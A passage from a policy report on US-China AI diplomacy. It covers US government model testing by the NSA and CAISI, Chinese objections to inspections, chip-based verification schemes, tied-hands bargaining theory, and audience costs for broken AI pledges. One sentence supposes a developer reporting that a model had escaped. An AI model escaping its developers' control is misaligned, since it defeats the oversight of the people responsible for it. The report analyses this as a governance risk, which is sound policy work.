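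The testing programme is only partly voluntary. Breaking Defense (2026) pointed out that a developer can refuse to hand over its model but cannot opt out of the NSA's assessment, and may never learn the result. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and judges who meets it, with no outsider to catch mistakes. It proposes that government-funded research centres with security clearances act as independent assessors. In August the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said that the agency wanted access to every model, according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026). Nextgov/FCW's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026) reported that the White House nonetheless left open-weight models out of the programme.

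The order concerns domestic testing, but it also affects what Bessent can negotiate. American officials cannot tell their Chinese counterparts at what point they consider a model dangerous, because the benchmark is secret. A shared testing standard for hacking would require the government to declassify part of the benchmark. In practice, declassification would need the NSA's cooperation, so the order probably strengthened the agency's informal veto.

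The Energy Department has more experience with secret tests. Since April 2024 its National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the country's nuclear weapons, has examined Anthropic's models in a top-secret setting to see whether they could help someone build a nuclear or radiological weapon. Asia Society reports that the agency and Anthropic also developed software that detects dangerous nuclear questions, and that other developers are learning the method through an industry group. Asia Society suggests that such weapons may be the easiest technical subject to discuss with Beijing, since neither government wants third parties to acquire them. Hacking, the focus of the June order, is harder to discuss because Washington accuses China of breaking into American infrastructure.

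#### CAISI's troubles

CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, has the government's largest group of specialists in evaluating frontier models. In May 2026 it signed agreements to test models from Google, Microsoft and xAI before release, having already renegotiated earlier agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The June order does not name CAISI, but it gives the Commerce Secretary a consulting role through the head of CAISI's parent institute. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) did not find this provision in the earlier draft.

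By then CAISI had lost one director. In April the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, and then replaced him with Chris Fall, a former Energy Department official. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, reports that the department changed its mind while Burns was still completing the hiring process. Asia Society says the White House pushed him out after four days because of his time at Anthropic. Fall resigned after a few months.

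In June officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations while agencies carried out the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* describes a fight inside the White House over who would review models and how much the public would see. The evaluations had still not appeared in November, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). The centre had no permanent head, and its budget was $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives. The administration had renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

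CAISI knows how to test a model for many dangers, but no company or federal agency has a legal duty to act on its findings, as Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* explains. Asia Society calls this problem an "expertise-authority gap". The security agencies have more political influence, but apart from the NSA's work on hacking and the Energy Department's on nuclear weapons, they have less experience judging how models behave. Under the June order, even the NSA cannot stop a model's release.

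The White House has tried to bring the two closer. In October it planned to move three senior CAISI officials into the White House, citing problems coordinating with the Commerce Department (Reuters, *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, 2026). The same month Trump put Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, in charge of AI policy, a job that includes broad questions of domestic technology and the economy (DiMolfetta, *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*, 2026). These changes might help the testers get heard by people who can act, but they might also make CAISI's findings easier to suppress. They also make CAISI a more awkward partner for Chinese scientists, who would be dealing with staff close to an intelligence chief. According to Asia Society, CAISI has so far had little serious contact with China's safety researchers.

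### What China's security agencies might object to

Some of the objections that China's army and security ministries might raise to inspections are grounded in China's past conduct, but others are guesses based on each body's role.

| Possible objection | Who might raise it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring hardware could contain a back door | Cyberspace Administration of China | Documented: in July 2025 it summoned Nvidia over suspected back doors in the H20 chip |
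| Inspectors could be spies | Foreign Ministry and the army | Documented for nuclear tests in the 1990s; inferred for AI |
| Inspections could send secret data abroad | Security ministries | A 2021 law restricts giving data to foreign courts and police; inferred for inspectors |
| Inspectors could learn which companies work for the army | The army | Inferred from its search for useful commercial technology |
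| Tests could show how far China lags | The army and party leaders | Inferred from Chinese arguments about nuclear secrecy |

During the test ban negotiations of the 1990s, Chinese diplomats wanted inspections to require the approval of two thirds of the treaty's executive council, but they settled for 30 of its 51 members. China therefore accepted some inspections in principle once it had made them harder to start.

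Chinese officials have long argued that a country with a small nuclear arsenal depends on secrecy for its safety, since an enemy that knew where every missile was might destroy them all. By the same reasoning, the country with weaker AI would be more reluctant to reveal its capabilities. American agencies worry more that China would copy what its inspectors saw. Equal inspection rights would therefore not look equal to the two sides, and terms that reassure one may not reassure the other.

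### Why a pledge was easier

The pledge to keep humans involved in military decisions, which Bessent announced after Shenzhen, avoided nearly all of these problems. Neither army had to show the other anything, so the trade-off between transparency and security did not arise.

The pledge also committed armed forces to little that they did not already want. Since 2012 a Pentagon directive has required that autonomous weapons let commanders exercise appropriate judgment over the use of force. China's Communist Party insists on controlling its army and does not want to hand control of a war to software. Human control also protects both sides from accidents. American and Chinese experts warned in September that if an AI system interfered with a nuclear command network, leaders might have only minutes to decide whether the other country had attacked (AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose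 nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, 2026). Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) suggests that AI agreements may have more potential in the nuclear field than elsewhere.

It is too early to say that the pledge has been ratified domestically, which would mean that both armed forces change or confirm their orders. How the pledge would work also remains unexplained. The agencies have not defeated a proposal for inspections, because neither government appears to have made one. The difference between the two cases fits the argument about disclosure, but it also fits the simpler explanation that leaders began with the easiest item. The argument would be tested if Washington and Beijing proposed to inspect each other's drones to confirm that a person must approve each strike. If both armies accepted, the argument would be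 wrong.

### Would better verification remove the objection?

Several proposals aim to lower N, the transparency that verification needs. Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) describes one in detail. AI chips would occasionally store a fingerprint of the model they were training, a short number calculated from the model's weights that does not reveal them. The developer would keep a record of the training. Inspectors would examine a sample of chips and repeat small parts of the training on computers that both sides trusted, to see whether the fingerprints matched the record. This would show whether the developer had broken the rule, without giving inspectors a copy of the model.

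| Proposal | What foreigners would learn | Objection likely to remain |
|---|---|---|
| Count chips in civilian data centres | Approximate computing capacity | Military sites could hide a violation |
| Track where chips are | Locations, perhaps including secret ones | The chip maker could add a back door |
| Record training on the chip | Whether a training run broke the rules | The recorder could leak secrets or give false results |
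| Test models over a controlled connection | What a model can do | Hacking tests could reveal usable software flaws |
| Mark military AI so that it looks different | Which systems are military | An enemy could use the marks in wartime |

Chip-based checks mostly move the objection from the inspector to the device. The Chinese authorities already suspect American chips, and the NSA would be just as suspicious of Chinese ones. Nuclear experts met this problem in the 1990s, when they designed equipment that would measure a warhead and show only a green or red light. The warhead's owner had to be sure the machine leaked nothing, and the inspector had to be sure the owner had not rigged it. The United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency worked on such devices from 1996 to 2002, but no treaty has used them.

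Limiting what inspectors may see has a better record. Under New START, the American-Russian nuclear treaty that expired in February 2026, inspectors counted the warheads on a missile while covers hid their shape. Inspectors of AI systems could similarly count chips and measure electricity use without seeing any code. This would largely address the agencies' fears about secrets, but it would verify only compliance with a limit on computing power.

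Vaynman and Volpe propose using watermarks or separate hardware to distinguish military AI from civilian AI, with a "cartel" of leading states and companies enforcing the standards. Inspectors could then examine civilian systems without gaining access to military ones. Companies might join to keep access to government contracts. But armed forces would have to either stop using ordinary commercial models or accept inspections of the models they share with civilians. This would be a large concession for the Pentagon, which buys from the same laboratories that a treaty would regulate.

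Security agencies would most easily accept a scheme that counts chips in civilian data centres and exempts military ones. Supporters would have to keep the exemption small enough for the limit on training to matter, because a government could move a forbidden training run into an exempt building. The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty exempted underground tests, and the American weapons laboratories moved almost all of their testing underground.

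## Do tied hands win a better bargain?

A stubborn Senate can help a president in negotiations abroad. During the Panama Canal negotiations, the American Secretary of State warned the Panamanians several times that a new treaty would have to satisfy at least 67 senators. Putnam adds that Carter wrote to Omar Torrijos, Panama's leader, that further American concessions would put ratification at risk. The warning was accurate, since the Senate approved each of the two canal treaties in 1978 with 68 votes, one more than required.

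In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, the economist Thomas Schelling (1980) explained why such warnings might work. He wrote that a negotiator's power often rests on a "manifest inability to make concessions". A government that is free to strike the best deal it can get may end up conceding, because its partners believe it would rather concede than end the talks. But if the law fixes its position, and Congress clearly will not meet in time to change the law, its partners have to accommodate that position. Political scientists now use the term "Schelling conjecture" for the idea that a negotiator whose hands are tied at home can get better terms abroad.

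### What has to be true

The conjecture depends on four premises. The limit must be real, meaning that someone at home would refuse the terms in question. The foreign government must believe this, and it must prefer a deal within the limit to no agreement. Finally, the negotiator must be unable to loosen the limit easily, for example by winning over senators with side payments or by choosing a form of agreement that needs no vote.

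The foreign government has an interest in challenging the last premise. Putnam notes that it may insist the negotiator secure room for manoeuvre at home before talks begin. *Untying Hands* (Quek 2021) studies disputes in which one state ties its own hands and the other tries to untie them.

Suppose that State A and State B always split the overlap on the invented scale evenly. If State A's leader can decide alone, any deal from 45 to 70 is possible, and the two states agree on 57.5. If the legislature must consent and will go no higher than 50, they agree on 47.5, which is 10 points lower and nearer to what State A wants. If the legislature will go no higher than 35, there is still no deal.

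With these numbers, State A would do best with a ceiling of exactly 45, but to choose it, its leader would have to know State B's exact floor. In the last column of the table, the leader knows only that the floor is equally likely to be 40 or 50.

| State A's ceiling | Deal if B's floor is 45 | Deal if B's floor is 40 or 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 70 (leader alone) | 57.5 | Certain, at 57.5 on average |
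| 50 | 47.5 | Certain, at 47.5 on average |
| 45 | 45 | An even chance, at 42.5 |
| 35 | None | None |

The leader regards a deal at 70 as no better than failure, so a deal's value is its distance below 70. When the floor is uncertain, a ceiling of 50 is worth 22.5 points on average. A ceiling of 45 produces a better deal, but only half the time, so its average value is 13.75, only slightly more than the 12.5 the leader could expect with no legislature.

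#### Bluffing

A leader who says the legislature will accept no more than 50, when it would accept 60, is bluffing. Clark, Duchesne and Meunier (2000), in *Domestic and International Asymmetries in United States–European Union Trade Negotiations*, think Schelling was most interested in this kind of deception. A bluff works only if the foreign government is badly informed, whereas a real limit can improve a deal even when everyone has complete information.

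Clark and colleagues expect negotiators to bluff more about their legislatures than about themselves, because a counterpart can study the negotiator in person but not the absent legislature. They describe two roles a negotiator can choose. The "good cop" would personally accept 60 but blames a legislature that will go no higher than 50. The "bad cop" personally demands 50 and promises that the legislature will ratify whatever the two negotiators agree. The good cop tends to win a larger share, while the bad cop makes an agreement more likely.

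Blaming the legislature has another drawback. If State B doubts that State A will ratify a deal, the deal is worth less to State B, and Putnam expects it to ask for larger side payments. State B may even pretend to have doubts to get them. A leader who rouses public opinion to prove that the limit is real may also be unable to calm the public when it is time to ratify a compromise.

### What the models find

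Formal models of the conjecture give different results, partly because they are built on different assumptions about who knows what. Milner and Rosendorff (1996) wanted to explain why governments sign agreements that their own legislatures then reject, so in their model a government is unsure of its own legislature. They found that the conjecture holds only under narrow conditions. In an earlier model by Clark and Duchesne, the foreign government is unsure instead, and the conjecture holds much more widely.

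Milner and Rosendorff's assumption seems closer to the truth for the American side of an AI treaty. Senators publish their letters on AI, and Chinese diplomats can read them as easily as Bessent can. But nobody in either capital knows how a dozen undecided Republicans would vote on a treaty that has not been written.

In most early models only one side had a limit, but *International Bargaining with Two-Sided Domestic Constraints* (Tarar 2001) gave one to both. A negotiator under a tight limit does better than if neither side had one, as long as the other side's limit is loose or moderate. Suppose, on the scale, that State A's ceiling is 50 and State B's parliament raises its floor from 45 to 49. The deal lands at 49.5, which is worse for State A than 47.5 but much better than 57.5. Tarar also found that when the two sides are unsure of each other's limits, the result can be the reverse of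 what Schelling predicted. In one case they delay so long that both end up worse off than if neither had faced a limit.

The scale also assumes that a legislature votes once and that a refusal ends the matter. Jongryn Mo's 1994 model drops this assumption. In it, a domestic group can turn down an offer because it expects a better one later or expects to make the next offer itself. If the group is demanding, a foreign government gains less by waiting and so offers more now. Humphreys objects in *Strategic Ratification* that Mo has in effect turned the ratifiers into negotiators. Humphreys gives the ratifier only a yes-or-no vote but lets talks resume after a refusal. Even a ratifier that prefers every possible deal to the status quo then helps its own negotiator. This holds for a wide range of preferences, with exceptions when negotiators are very impatient and there are few ways to divide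 the gains.

The European Parliament's rejection of the SWIFT agreement fits Humphreys' model well, because talks resumed and produced a version with more supervision. The model fits the US Senate less well, because a treaty the Senate rejects seldom comes back.

*In the Shadow of Elections* (2023) presents a formal model in which voters choose leaders with the next negotiation in mind. In this model, hawkish leaders may reject deals that would benefit both countries, and in extreme cases they accept worse terms than a dovish leader would.

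### What happened in real negotiations

#### Farm subsidies, 1986 to 1993

The same domestic limit can first block a deal and then improve it. Clark and colleagues show this in the talks on farm subsidies between the United States and the European Community, the EU's predecessor. In 1987 the Americans proposed ending all such subsidies by 2000. France led a group of member states that would have vetoed anything close to this, and the most that all the members could agree to offer was less than the Americans would accept. The talks failed in December 1990 and again a year later.

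In 1992 the European Community reformed its farm policy, which gave its negotiators more freedom. That November they and the Americans reached the Blair House agreement, which would cut the volume of subsidised exports by 21 percent over six years. French farmers protested violently, and a new French government, elected in March 1993, threatened a veto. The Americans reopened the agreement and weakened it in the farmers' favour.

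An American deadline is part of the explanation. The president's authority to submit a trade deal to Congress for a simple yes-or-no vote expired on 15 December 1993. The deadline put the Americans in a hurry, which France could use against them, although Schelling had thought that a legislature's calendar could make a negotiator's position firmer.

#### Larger samples

Duchesne also studied 75 disputes between 1975 and 1993 in which the United States invoked Section 301, a law that lets it retaliate against unfair trade practices. The United States did worse against governments that faced tighter institutional limits at home. Clark and colleagues cite this in support of the conjecture. However, 20 of the disputes were with the European Community, the only main target with about as little to fear from a trade war as the United States had. Its size may explain its success just as well as its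 institutions do.

The case studies are less favourable to the tactic. *Double-Edged Diplomacy* (1993), edited by Evans, Jacobson and Putnam, collects eleven studies of negotiations on subjects including nuclear disarmament, human rights and trade. In the concluding chapter, Peter Evans found that leaders rarely tried to tie their own hands and usually failed when they did. The sample is small, and historians may have missed some successes because negotiators who bluff well have little reason to admit it. But Putnam, whose theory gave the tactic a central place, co-edited the book, so it is hard to dismiss the finding as a rival's criticism of his theory.

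Moravcsik (1994) argues in *Why the European Union Strengthens the State* that leaders seldom try to tie their own hands because they usually care more about freedom at home than about leverage abroad. Instead they "cut slack", using international talks to loosen domestic limits. Leaders decide which issues to negotiate and know more about the talks than their parliaments do. They can then present the result as a take-it-or-leave-it package. Reiter (2025), in *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*, raises a related doubt about Schelling's advice that leaders who threaten war should make backing down impossible or very damaging.

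Trump and Xi's choices on AI look like slack-cutting. They have used political commitments instead of treaties and have left the incident channel undefined. A president who wanted his hands tied would have announced early that he would submit any agreement to the Senate as a treaty.

### The record on AI

The tied-hands tactic has not yet clearly worked in any negotiation on AI. The EU came closest, in its 2025 trade talks with the United States.

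#### Europe's digital rules, 2025

Throughout those talks the Commission insisted that the EU's digital rules, including the AI Act, the Digital Markets Act and the Digital Services Act, were not open to negotiation. On 27 July, von der Leyen and Trump agreed on an American tariff of 15 percent on most European goods, half of what Trump had threatened to impose on 1 August. In a joint statement on 21 August, both sides promised to address "unjustified digital trade barriers", and the EU confirmed that it would not introduce fees for large users of telecoms networks. The statement did not commit the EU to change any of the three laws.

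The Commission was legally constrained because only Parliament and the Council could amend the acts, but it had some discretion over enforcement. It decides when to open cases and impose fines, and it can delay both without a vote. In early September it reportedly held back a fine against Google because its trade commissioner feared the fine would jeopardize a promised cut in American car tariffs. It imposed the €2.95 billion fine a few days later. In November it proposed the amendments to the AI Act, so the rules could evidently be changed when enough Europeans wanted it.

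The Americans gave ground by signing without any change to the EU's digital laws. But according to the conjecture, the EU should have won better terms overall, and its terms were poor. It accepted tariffs far above those of 2024, suspended its own retaliation and agreed to abolish its tariffs on American industrial goods. It may have made these concessions to protect its digital rules. Trump may also have cared more about tariffs and purchases than about platform law, in which case the EU held firm on a point that the Americans were ready to postpone.

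Washington also did not act as if it believed that Brussels was unable to change its digital rules. In November Howard Lutnick, the US Commerce Secretary, told European ministers that relief from steel tariffs depended on changes to those rules. He would have had little reason to ask again if he had been convinced that Brussels could not make the changes.

#### American chip controls

There seems to be no public record of an American negotiator telling China that Congress or the law ruled out a concession on chips. Officials have usually cited national security instead, and their own conduct weakened that argument. After the administration reversed its ban on Nvidia's H20 chip in July 2025, Bessent described the ban as a negotiating chip the United States had used in talks with China. In November 2025, as part of a trade truce, the Commerce Department suspended for a year a rule that extended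 export restrictions to the subsidiaries of blacklisted companies. The executive branch had imposed both restrictions and could lift them, so a Chinese negotiator had no reason to treat the controls as fixed.

The chip measures in the annual defence bill would change this. If Congress passes them, Bessent could truthfully say that he cannot release Blackwell-class chips, and Beijing could check the claim by reading the statute. The third premise, that China still prefers a deal, would then be the doubtful one. Refusing the chips gains Washington nothing if Beijing cares little about them, and if Beijing cares a great deal, it may decline to offer any safety commitment without them. Success would mean that China accepted, after the ban, terms it had refused while it still hoped for chips.

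#### Chinese law

No public account of the AI talks describes a Chinese negotiator citing domestic limits either, but China has cited them in two related disputes. In August 2020, weeks after Trump ordered the Chinese company ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business, Beijing added recommendation algorithms to the list of technologies that need an export licence. Chinese officials later cited this rule in opposing a forced sale. They said that under the framework the two governments reached in September 2025, ByteDance would license the algorithm instead of selling it. The Americans had made a concession, but Trump wanted to keep the app running and had repeatedly postponed the ban that Congress had enacted. The rule restricted ByteDance, not the government that wrote it, so Beijing was acting on a preference more than obeying a domestic limit.

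In the other dispute, Chinese regulators said for years that secrecy laws prevented an American watchdog, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, from inspecting the auditors of Chinese companies listed in New York. In 2020 Congress passed a law that would bar such companies from American exchanges after three years without inspections. China agreed to inspections in August 2022, and the Board reported that it had obtained full access that year. China later revised the confidentiality rule that had hindered them.

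This is much closer to what Schelling described, with the Americans as the side whose hands were tied. Their regulators could not waive the statute, which was public. But the law also threatened to expel more than a hundred Chinese companies from American markets, so China may have yielded to the threat rather than to the regulators' inability to withdraw it.

An American official who hears that Chinese law forbids foreign inspectors in a data centre should therefore ask who could change that law and what would persuade them to. Audit papers are an imperfect comparison, because China's army has much more to lose from an inspector seeing its computers than from one reading a company's accounts.

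## Do leaders pay at home for breaking AI pledges?

A public promise can constrain a negotiator, as a legislature can. A president who has told voters that no AI system will launch an attack without human approval might lose votes by breaking that promise. A foreign government that knows this has some reason to trust the promise. Political scientists use the term "audience costs" for the domestic penalty a leader faces for making a public commitment and then breaking it.

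In *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes*, Fearon (1994) modelled a crisis between two countries as a war of attrition. At each moment, each leader chooses whether to attack, back down or escalate. A leader who backs down is punished at home, and the punishment grows as the public confrontation continues. A bluffer would want to quit early, while the punishment is still small, so a leader who keeps escalating is probably willing to fight.

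### From a pledge to a punishment

Suppose an American president promises China that a person will approve every drone strike, and then lets software choose targets without that approval. Chinese leaders may trust the next American promise less, which is a loss of reputation abroad. Some American voters may object because they oppose letting software choose targets, whether or not there was a promise. The audience cost is only the extra disapproval at home caused by breaking the promise. In practice the effects overlap, because domestic opponents can criticize the leader for damaging the country's reputation.

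A broken pledge hurts a leader only if the pledge was public and people at home can see the breach, care about it, and have some way to punish the leader, such as an election, a hearing or a party revolt. Potter and Baum (2010), in *Democratic Peace, Domestic Audience Costs, and Political Communication*, argue that this requires a free press, since voters otherwise have no reliable way to learn that a policy failed. According to *Audience, agenda setting, and issue salience in international negotiations*, only interest groups and the most attentive citizens follow an obscure issue, and ordinary voters join them as it becomes prominent.

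A simple calculation shows why visibility matters. Let B be what a leader gains by breaking a pledge, p the probability that an audience finds out, and C the political damage if it does. A leader who cares only about these gains and losses will keep the pledge if p × C is larger than B. If the chance of exposure is one in ten, the damage must be more than ten times the gain for the leader to keep the pledge.

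### What the experiments found

Michael Tomz tested Fearon's idea in 2007 with a survey of more than a thousand American adults. Everyone read about a country that invaded its neighbour while the United States did nothing. In one version, the president had said from the start that the United States would stay out. In the other, the president had threatened to drive the invaders back. 33 percent disapproved of the president in the first version, and 49 percent did in the second.

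But the two presidents differ in more than consistency, because only one made a threat. In *Decomposing Audience Costs*, Kertzer and Brutger (2016) added a president who made the threat and carried it out. If people approve of this president less than of the one who stayed out, they call the difference a belligerence cost. Any further drop for the president who made the threat and then backed down is the inconsistency cost. Tomz measured the two costs together, so his method may overstate how much people care about broken promises. Hawks mostly objected to the inconsistency, while doves also objected to the threat itself. *What is the mechanism underlying audience costs?* (2019) raises incompetence as another explanation, since voters may think that a president who threatens and then does nothing is bad at the job.

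Chaudoin studied a broken trade agreement, which is closer to an AI pledge than a military threat is. In *Promises or Policies?* (Chaudoin, 2012), the draft of an article he published in 2014, about 3,500 Americans read about a fictional company that was losing sales to a cheaper European rival. The president restricted imports to save jobs. Some respondents also read that the restrictions would violate trade agreements and that Europe would sue at the World Trade Organization. The president's decision had the approval of 68.8 percent of respondents who read no argument against the restrictions, compared with 58.0 percent of those who read about the agreements.

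That 10.8-point drop came mainly from people with no opinion on trade. People who already favoured or opposed free trade reacted much less to the news of a broken agreement. The figure may overstate the effect of inconsistency, because respondents read about the lawsuit at the same time. In a follow-up survey, Chaudoin found that the prospect of foreign retaliation and a dislike of breaking the law each moved opinion more than inconsistency did.

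#### Objections from history

Survey respondents read a plain account of what the president promised and did, but real crises are seldom so clear. Jack Snyder and Erica Borghard looked for audience costs in crises since 1945 and found hardly any. They argued that leaders avoid unambiguous threats to keep their options open, and that the public cares more about whether a policy is good than whether it is consistent. Authoritarian governments that were threatened by democracies also did not interpret the threats in the way the theory predicts. Marc Trachtenberg examined a dozen crises between great powers and found none in which audience costs mattered much.

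These findings do not show that voters would forgive a clearly broken promise. If leaders expect punishment, they will avoid promises they might have to break, and historians will find few cases. But this explanation is hardly more encouraging for AI diplomacy, because it implies leaders will prefer vague pledges.

#### Promises of restraint

Most of this research concerns threats to use force, but an AI pledge is usually a promise not to do something. *Commitment and Consistency in Audience Costs Theory* (Levy, McKoy and colleagues, 2015) argues that if people value consistency, they should also punish a president who promises to stay out of a war and then joins it. Its survey experiment found such a penalty, though a smaller one than for backing down from a threat. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), a paper on how the United States could reassure rivals about its use of advanced AI, cites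 a 2025 experiment by Takei that also found audience costs for broken assurances.

A dislike of inconsistency probably carries over to promises of restraint, but two differences weaken its effect. First, a government can break a promise of restraint in secret, while everyone can see when an army fails to come to a neighbour's rescue. Second, in the experiments on threats, the hawks who cared most about inconsistency also wanted the president to act. A president who breaks a promise to restrain military AI gives hawks a policy they may like, and Chaudoin's results suggest that this would weaken their objection to the broken promise. Doves would be angrier, but many of them would have opposed the policy even without the promise.

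### Audiences in China

China's leaders don't face competitive national elections, but they still have domestic audiences. In 2008 Jessica Weeks argued that autocrats face audience costs when members of the ruling elite have the incentive and ability to act together to punish them, and foreign governments can see that this might happen. Her statistical analysis of military disputes found that most autocracies generate audience costs about as well as democracies do. The exceptions include personal dictatorships, whose leaders can jail or dismiss potential opponents. By this reasoning, Xi Jinping is probably less vulnerable to such punishment than his recent predecessors were, because he has carried out purges and balanced senior officials against one another.

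Jessica Chen Weiss studied nationalist protest in China. Anti-foreign demonstrations can turn against the government, and stopping them can make it look unpatriotic. Allowing them is therefore risky, and so a credible sign that the government will not easily compromise. In May 1999, after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, the authorities let students protest outside American diplomatic buildings. They prevented protests in April 2001, after an American spy plane collided with a Chinese fighter, which helped signal that they wanted a settlement.

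Weiss and Allan Dafoe later ran two survey experiments in China about territorial and maritime disputes. Respondents disapproved more of inaction when the government had explicitly threatened force, but they approved of vague threats even when the government did nothing. Approval also rose when the government justified its restraint by pointing to future success. A Chinese leader therefore has good reason to make tough but vague threats, and can explain away a retreat.

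Domestic politics gives Xi little reason to keep a promise of restraint on military AI. Chinese nationalists would be more likely to object to a limit Washington had requested than to a secret breach of it. Most Chinese citizens may not know of the pledge that Bessent attributed to Xi, since Xinhua did not report it. Army commanders would know what their own systems do, but they would be the ones breaking the pledge.

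### Could anyone see a breach of the Shenzhen understanding?

An American audience would also struggle to identify a breach, because Bessent worded the pledge in more than one way. Another wording, quoted by AsiaOne, is that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". An administration accused of breaking the pledge could cite whichever version it had kept.

Armed forces keep their targeting software secret, so voters would probably learn of a breach only through a leak, an inspector general's report or a congressional hearing. Even an honest investigator would probably judge the Pentagon by its own directive on autonomous weapons, not by the understanding with China. The directive allows such weapons if senior officials approve them after a review, so the Pentagon could follow it and still break the broadest version of what Bessent announced.

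Voters and Congress also have only weak ways to punish a president for breaking a pledge. The Constitution bars Trump from running for a third term. Voters could punish the Republican candidate in 2028, but that candidate may not have made the pledge. The new Democratic committee chairs could hold hearings, though most would criticise Trump's foreign policy anyway.

Americans could more easily see a failure of the incident channel, for example if California learned from a developer that a model had escaped and newspapers reported that the White House had never told Beijing. But few would be likely to punish a president for keeping an American company's accident from China, and some members of Congress would praise the decision. If China hid an accident that later harmed Americans, they would be much angrier, but mostly at Beijing.

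### Would voters care?

No published experiment seems to have measured how voters react when a leader breaks an AI pledge. The nearest work measures which AI policies people want. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) report a December 2025 survey of 14,239 people in seven countries. Respondents compared pairs of invented proposals that varied in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or companies made the rules, and whether the rules were national or international. Across all the countries, respondents were about 12 percentage points more likely to choose proposals that put safety first than those that put innovation first.

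The preference for international rules was only about a quarter as strong. It did not hold in the two countries that matter most here, since Americans showed no clear preference between national and international rules and Chinese respondents preferred national ones. Support for international rules was stronger for military AI than for AI at work or in policing, but that result pools all seven countries. A president who abandoned an international agreement but kept strict rules at home might therefore lose little support.

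Americans are more enthusiastic about a specific ban. The Program for Public Consultation's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports a summer 2025 survey of 1,202 adults. After reading arguments on both sides, 74 percent favoured working towards a treaty to ban lethal autonomous weapons, with an international agency to enforce it. Republicans and Democrats supported it almost equally, and overall support was down from 81 percent in 2024. At least 60 percent also found the opposing arguments convincing. A president who broke such a treaty could use one of those arguments, that enemies could gain the upper hand.

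Voters also seem willing to accept some competitive loss. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* found in April 2026 that most American voters would choose stricter AI rules even if China might take the lead. But the question was about domestic rules and did not mention any pledge.

Party loyalty may protect Trump less than expected. In *An Experiment on Political Polarization and Audience Costs*, Evers, Fisher and Schaaf asked Americans during the 2016 presidential transition how they would judge Trump if he made a threat and backed down. Republicans and Democrats punished him equally. But opinions of Trump have had a decade to harden, and voters can recognise an empty threat more easily than a breach of the Shenzhen understanding.

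On this evidence, voters would probably not punish a leader much for weakening a vague summit declaration. To do so, they would need to know about the declaration, agree on what it required and prefer the policy it promised. A new experiment could test this. Researchers would first ask respondents what they think of autonomous weapons, and later tell all of them that the army had let software choose targets. One group would also read that the president had made a vague promise to China not to do this, and another would read a precise version of the same promise. Comparing each group with respondents who read about no promise would show how much disapproval came from breaking that promise.

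### Making a pledge costlier to break

Voters are not the only possible source of a cost. In *Decoding Intentions* (2023), Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, applied the theory of costly signals to AI. A signal is costly if a sender who did not mean it would be reluctant to pay for it. They describe four kinds:

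- Tying hands means making a public commitment that would be embarrassing to break, such as a promise to test models.
- Sunk costs are paid at the start, for example by building testing facilities.
- Installment costs continue over time, as with regular accounting for the chips in data centres.
- Reducible costs are paid at the start but can be recovered through later behaviour. Investment in models whose workings are easier to interpret is one example.

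Audience costs belong to the first kind. The other kinds may suit a pledge between Washington and Beijing better, because they do not depend on Chinese voters or a free Chinese press. If China let outsiders count the chips in its civilian data centres every year, the United States could see whether China was still bearing the cost.

*Demonstrating Restraint* warns that even a sincere public promise may not be enough when the stakes are very high. If a country expected advanced AI to give it decisive power over its rivals, the gain from breaking a pledge (B in the earlier calculation) could be enormous, and other countries might become too weak to punish it. Ordinary embarrassment at home would then be a poor safeguard, though it could still help protect smaller promises, such as a duty to report incidents.

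Better wording would let people recognise a breach of those smaller promises, and monitoring would make them more likely to hear about it. The last column of this table gives invented examples.

| Pledge | What outsiders can check now | Wording and monitoring that would expose a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Human control over the use of nuclear weapons (Lima, 2024) | Official statements | Each leader certifies every year that no AI system can authorise a launch |
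| Incident channel (Washington, 2026) | Whether officials say it exists | A list of incidents that each side must report within 72 hours, with the yearly number of reports made public |
| Humans involved in military decisions (Shenzhen, 2026) | Almost nothing | A named officer approves each target, and the Pentagon's inspector general reports violations to Congress |

Making an AI pledge legally binding would probably also increase public opposition to breaking it. In a 2008 experiment by Tomz that Chaudoin describes, telling respondents that an embargo on Burma would violate international law raised opposition to the embargo by about 17 points. Chaudoin's follow-up suggests that the text should also state what the other country may do in response to a breach, since retaliation worried his respondents more than inconsistency did.

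Monitoring need not reveal everything to the public. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, includes a pledge from Cold War arms control not to interfere with the other side's satellites and other remote sensors. It also protects whistleblowers and offers them asylum, which would matter most in China, where an engineer who exposed a breach could not count on help from newspapers or courts. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests making cheating slow as well as visible, so that a forbidden training run would take more than 100 times as long, which would reduce the gain from a breach even if voters never heard of it.

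Precise wording makes it harder to reach an agreement. A general who would accept "human involvement" might fight a rule that required an officer to approve every target, and a president might not want to give critics such a clear standard. American negotiators could start with reporting deadlines, which developers already face under state law, and postpone targeting rules until both armed forces have said which decisions they would reserve for people.

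## Bargaining between democratic and authoritarian governments

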